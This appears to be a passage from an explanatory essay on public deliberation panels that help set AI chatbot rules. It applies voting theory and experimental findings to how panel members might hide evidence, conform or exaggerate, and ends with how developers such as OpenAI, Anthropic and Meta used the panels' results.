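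In the third project, members never meet. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write an opinion in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows members the leading statements. Members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to write a new set.

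In 75 groups, one person wrote statements to compete with the machine's and was promised a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. In further experiments, groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question widening by about eight percentage points on average. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no similar change.

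### Voting against the evidence

Panels can go wrong even when all the members want the same thing. Suppose five people must decide whether a chatbot may advise on medicine doses. They all want to allow it if it is safe and forbid it if it isn't, and at first they think it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each has privately read one test report, which has a 70% chance of being right. The chatbot gets permission only if all five vote yes.

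A member whose report was bad might still conclude that she should vote yes. Her vote matters only if the other four all vote yes. If they are voting according to their reports, then four reports were good and only hers was bad, and the probability that the chatbot is safe is 93%.

But if everyone with a bad report always voted yes, a yes vote would no longer be evidence of a good report. In equilibrium, members with bad reports vote yes 58% of the time.

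| Rule and behavior | Chatbot allowed if safe | Chatbot allowed if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own report | 17% | 0.2% |
| Unanimity, everyone reasons strategically | 51% | 18% |
| Majority, everyone follows their own report | 84% | 16% |

When members reason strategically, a unanimity rule lets through slightly more unsafe chatbots than majority rule and far fewer safe ones, even though it looks like a strong safeguard. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In this example, even a very large panel that needed unanimity would allow an unsafe chatbot about 23% of the time, while under majority rule the error would shrink towards zero as the panel grew.

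Voters under majority rule can also have reason to ignore their own evidence. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which voters choose a policy for a virus. If the virus is dangerous, 90% of them receive a warning, and if it isn't, 40% do. Suppose both cases are equally likely beforehand and ten people vote according to whether they received a warning. An eleventh voter can change the result only if the others split five to five. That split would be very unusual for a dangerous virus, so if it happens, the virus is about 98% likely to be harmless, even if the eleventh voter received a warning.

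Few AI panels require unanimity, but some have rules that come close. A statement on Polis could fail because of dissent in one of the two groups, and the Habermas Machine looks for statements that everyone can endorse.

### A result she would rather not mention

These examples assume that members can't talk before they vote. In a real panel they can, so they have to decide what to reveal.

Suppose Maya, Omar and Lena are voting by majority on whether a chatbot should remember users' past conversations. Maya dislikes this because of privacy. She has read the results of a trial that tested whether memory helps the chatbot notice when a user is in crisis. Omar and Lena haven't read them. They think there is a 40% chance that memory helps, and they will vote for it if their estimate reaches 50%. A good trial result would raise their estimate to 70% and a bad one would lower it to 10%, and they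 consider the two results equally likely.

The result was good. Maya would lose 10 points' worth of privacy if the chatbot had memory, but she cares about users in crisis and would gain 12 points if memory helped them. At a 70% chance that memory helps them, her expected gain is 8.4 points, so she still prefers no memory by 1.6 points. If she shares the result, Omar and Lena will vote for memory and she will be 1.6 points worse off. If she says nothing and they infer nothing from her silence, they will vote against it.

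Maya would share some good results. If the trial had raised the chance to 90%, memory would be worth 0.8 points to her overall, and she would want to tell the others. She has a reason to stay silent only when the evidence would convince Omar and Lena but not her, which here means a chance between 50% and 83%.

Maya's silence also works only if Omar and Lena don't guess the result from it. She would have been happy to announce a bad result, so if they know that she has read the trial, they should infer from her silence that the result was good, and they will vote for memory anyway. If they aren't sure whether she has read it, they can't infer this as confidently. If they think the chance that she has read it is below 50%, they will vote against memory and her silence will have worked.

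A developer can therefore make hiding evidence pointless by giving everyone the same briefing, as Meta's forums did, or by telling members who has seen what. But a briefing can't include what members know from their own lives, such as how a chatbot responded to a sick relative. That knowledge is one of the main reasons to ask the public, and it is also the easiest to hide or invent.

The voting rule affects who has a reason to hide information. If the memory proposal needed a unanimous vote, Maya could share the trial and then block the proposal. But if Omar strongly favored memory and had read a bad result, he would have a reason to hide it, because he would need Maya's vote.

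In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under unanimity, members can all be expected to reveal everything they know only if they are known to share the same preferences. Majority rule can support full honesty in a wider range of cases, provided that members are unsure what the others want. Under unanimity, the member most reluctant to accept a proposal decides, so every keener member has a reason to exaggerate the case for it. Under majority rule, the deciding member may be more or less keen than the speaker, and a speaker who doesn't know which can't tell whether exaggerating would help.

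### When members can talk

Discussion can also prevent errors caused by strategic voting. If the five members who had read reports on medicine doses told one another what the reports said, they could allow the chatbot whenever at least three reports were good. Nobody would gain by lying, since they all want the same thing. They could then all vote the same way and would be right 84% of the time, even under a rule requiring unanimity.

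Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv generalize this point in *Deliberative Voting* (2007). They prove that once members can talk, every voting rule except unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Suppose five people reach a shared conclusion through discussion and all vote for it. If the rule requires three or four votes, one defector can't change the result, so the members can carry out the same agreement under either rule. If the rule requires all five, one defector can block it. What members tell one another therefore matters more than whether the threshold is a simple majority or four-fifths. But the theorem only describes which outcomes are possible, and a panel may still settle on a bad one.

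Laboratory experiments suggest that people share more than self-interest would predict. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that when people couldn't talk, many voted against their own evidence under a unanimity rule, much as the theory predicts. But groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory does not predict.

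In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let some groups chat freely before voting. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. Without discussion, different voting rules produced clearly different decisions. With discussion, these differences shrank and decisions improved, because members consistently told the group what evidence they had seen.

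These participants decided about abstract states of the world for modest sums, and their evidence was a single random signal. Reporting such a signal honestly is easier than admitting that a trial supports a policy one finds offensive. The experiments show that strangers often volunteer information when they have little reason to care about their reputation. This is encouraging for panels that meet once, but it is weaker evidence about panels whose members know one another.

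### Pressure to agree

Some people stay quiet because dissent is uncomfortable. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although the right one was obvious. They conformed much less often if they could write their answers privately or if one other person dissented.

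*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews evidence that online communities punish unusual views and that a few people dominate when anyone can comment without limit. Some platforms therefore limit how often people can comment or require them to engage with other people's views before adding their own.

The video platform for Meta's forum managed the speaking queue, prompted people who hadn't volunteered to talk, and stepped in if someone was uncivil. These features give quiet members a chance to speak, but they can't make people comfortable expressing an unpopular opinion.

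Members' opinions did change. The share of American panelists who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and it rose in the other three countries too. The opinions of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together. Chang and colleagues also surveyed 1,108 people who had volunteered but weren't invited to the discussions, which helps rule out outside events as the cause of the changes. This comparison can't show whether members were persuaded by arguments or went along with the mood of the event.

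The Habermas Machine removes much of the social pressure, because members write alone and never face one another. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Even so, when discussions began with disagreement, the majority side grew more often (in 29% to 32% of them) than the minority side did (in 20% to 26%).

This shift doesn't prove that people were conforming. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how often a group saw majority-leaning statements and how far its members moved towards the majority. A majority may also have better arguments on average. But a member who sees which statement won the group's vote learns something about what the others think, and may change an answer for that reason alone.

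*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. A developer has a practical reason to share this concern, since a statement that everyone can accept may leave out what they disagree about. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

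### Secret votes and public reasons

A secret vote protects members from retaliation and embarrassment. It also makes votes hard to buy, since a member can't prove to a buyer how they voted. But secrecy equally protects a member who votes for selfish reasons or hasn't read the briefing.

Public discussion discourages selfish and unsupported arguments. Someone who has to give reasons in front of others will find it harder to defend "this would be good for my business" than "this would be good for patients", and other members can ask for evidence. The political theorist Jon Elster called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". People may still start with a selfish conclusion and look for a respectable reason to support it, but some conclusions have no such reason.

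In 1993, the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found signs of conformity, but found that less experienced members came better prepared. Publicity therefore seems to encourage effort and discourage dissent. The committee's members were career officials with reputations to protect, so the effect on an anonymous member of the public is probably smaller.

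A panel can hold an open discussion and then ask for each person's judgment in private, as Meta's forum did with its questionnaire. Members have to defend what they say in the discussion, but they don't have to vote in front of the people they argued with. Private voting protects honest judgments but doesn't make people share evidence, so Maya could still hide the trial from Omar and Lena.

Neither kind of vote does much against an organised group that sends its own people. Selection by lot helps because a group can't choose who gets invited, but people can decline. Only 1,545 of the roughly 16,300 people surveyed for Meta's forum took part, although some of the rest were assigned to the comparison group. If members of a campaign group are 1% of the public and ten times as likely to accept as everyone else, they will make up about 9% of the panel. Weighting the results by age, gender and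 education won't correct this if the campaigners resemble everyone else in those respects.

### Writing instead of talking

Members who write statements and rate them separately can't interrupt one another, and nobody has to contradict a confident speaker. They can still exaggerate.

On Polis, a few votes could decide whether a statement became a rule. Members cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 139 for each of the 275 statements that remained. Suppose 50 members of the smaller group vote on a statement and 42 of them agree with it. If 90% of the larger group also agrees, the statement scores 0.756 and passes. If two of the 42 switch to "disagree", the score falls to 0.72 and the statement fails.

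A member might have a reason to vote against a statement they like. The researchers kept only 95 ideas, so each one that failed made room for another. A member who mildly favors politeness and strongly favors free speech could do best by voting against politeness, which is a form of burying. Members of this panel could hardly have planned such a vote, since they couldn't know where the cut-off would fall or which group Polis would put them in. Planning one would be easier for a later panel if the developer used the same method, because the formula is now public.

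Members of a group using the Habermas Machine could try to move the group statement by exaggerating, as people can when a developer averages their answers. Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions made up 29% of the average group, and that their weight was 29% in the first statement and 36% in the version revised after members criticized it. Suppose the majority's average position is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the minority's is 3. With a weight of 36% for the minority, the revised statement lands at 6.2. If the minority pretends to be at 0 and the weight stays the same, the statement moves to about 5.1, which is closer to the minority's real position.

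In practice, the weight might not stay the same, because the system picks statements that it predicts all members will rank highly. If a member exaggerates their opinion, the system could mispredict what they would accept. The system uses rankings instead of ratings, so members can't gain simply by overstating how much they like or dislike a statement. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that the Habermas Machine assumes opinions are sincere, and that people might learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. The paper calls for tests in which people try to manipulate it.

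OpenAI has tried a format in which members don't exchange views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rank chatbot answers and then rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. People could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so participants could not conform to each other's views.

Deliberation doesn't rule out exaggeration. In the full version of the resulting scoring system, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A participant who understood the formula could match that weight alone by writing a criterion and giving it the top rating of 10, because its weight would be 10 × 1 = 10. Hitzig and colleagues did remove unclear and irrelevant criteria, and they present the data as a research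 tool that others can aggregate differently.

Participants who never hear from one another also miss objections they hadn't thought of. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes the original study, notes that people judged answers without weighing competing principles. They might approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. Such an answer is honest, but the person might have changed it after hearing from a parent or teacher. Written formats could show people the strongest objection to their answer and let them revise it privately.

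### What the developer does with the answer

Panel members have more reason to take the work seriously if they expect it to change something, just as people answering unpaid surveys do. Huang and colleagues told members that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and then trained one as a research model. For Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from the project.

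The public's role in the current rules is less clear. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have. Its acknowledgments list colleagues and external reviewers but no public panel.

OpenAI used its 2025 study to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with a model's reading of that document about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

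Meta's forums have led to a larger collaboration. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 event at which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part. Members were cautious about letting agents handle medical and financial tasks but became more open if users had to approve the final step. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, more companies were due to join a 2026 forum.

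Both organisations describe the results as guidance for companies, but neither names a product that changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Even if that is true, a panel member who hears it can't tell whether a different answer would have changed anything.

If a developer promises to adopt whatever a panel decides, members have the clearest reason to take care, but companies and campaign groups also have more reason to influence them. The experiments with the Habermas Machine involved no such stakes, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* leaves open whether people would take part in good faith with such stakes. A developer could limit the risk by making a narrower promise in advance, such as to publish the panel's private votes and explain in writing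 why it accepted or rejected each recommendation.
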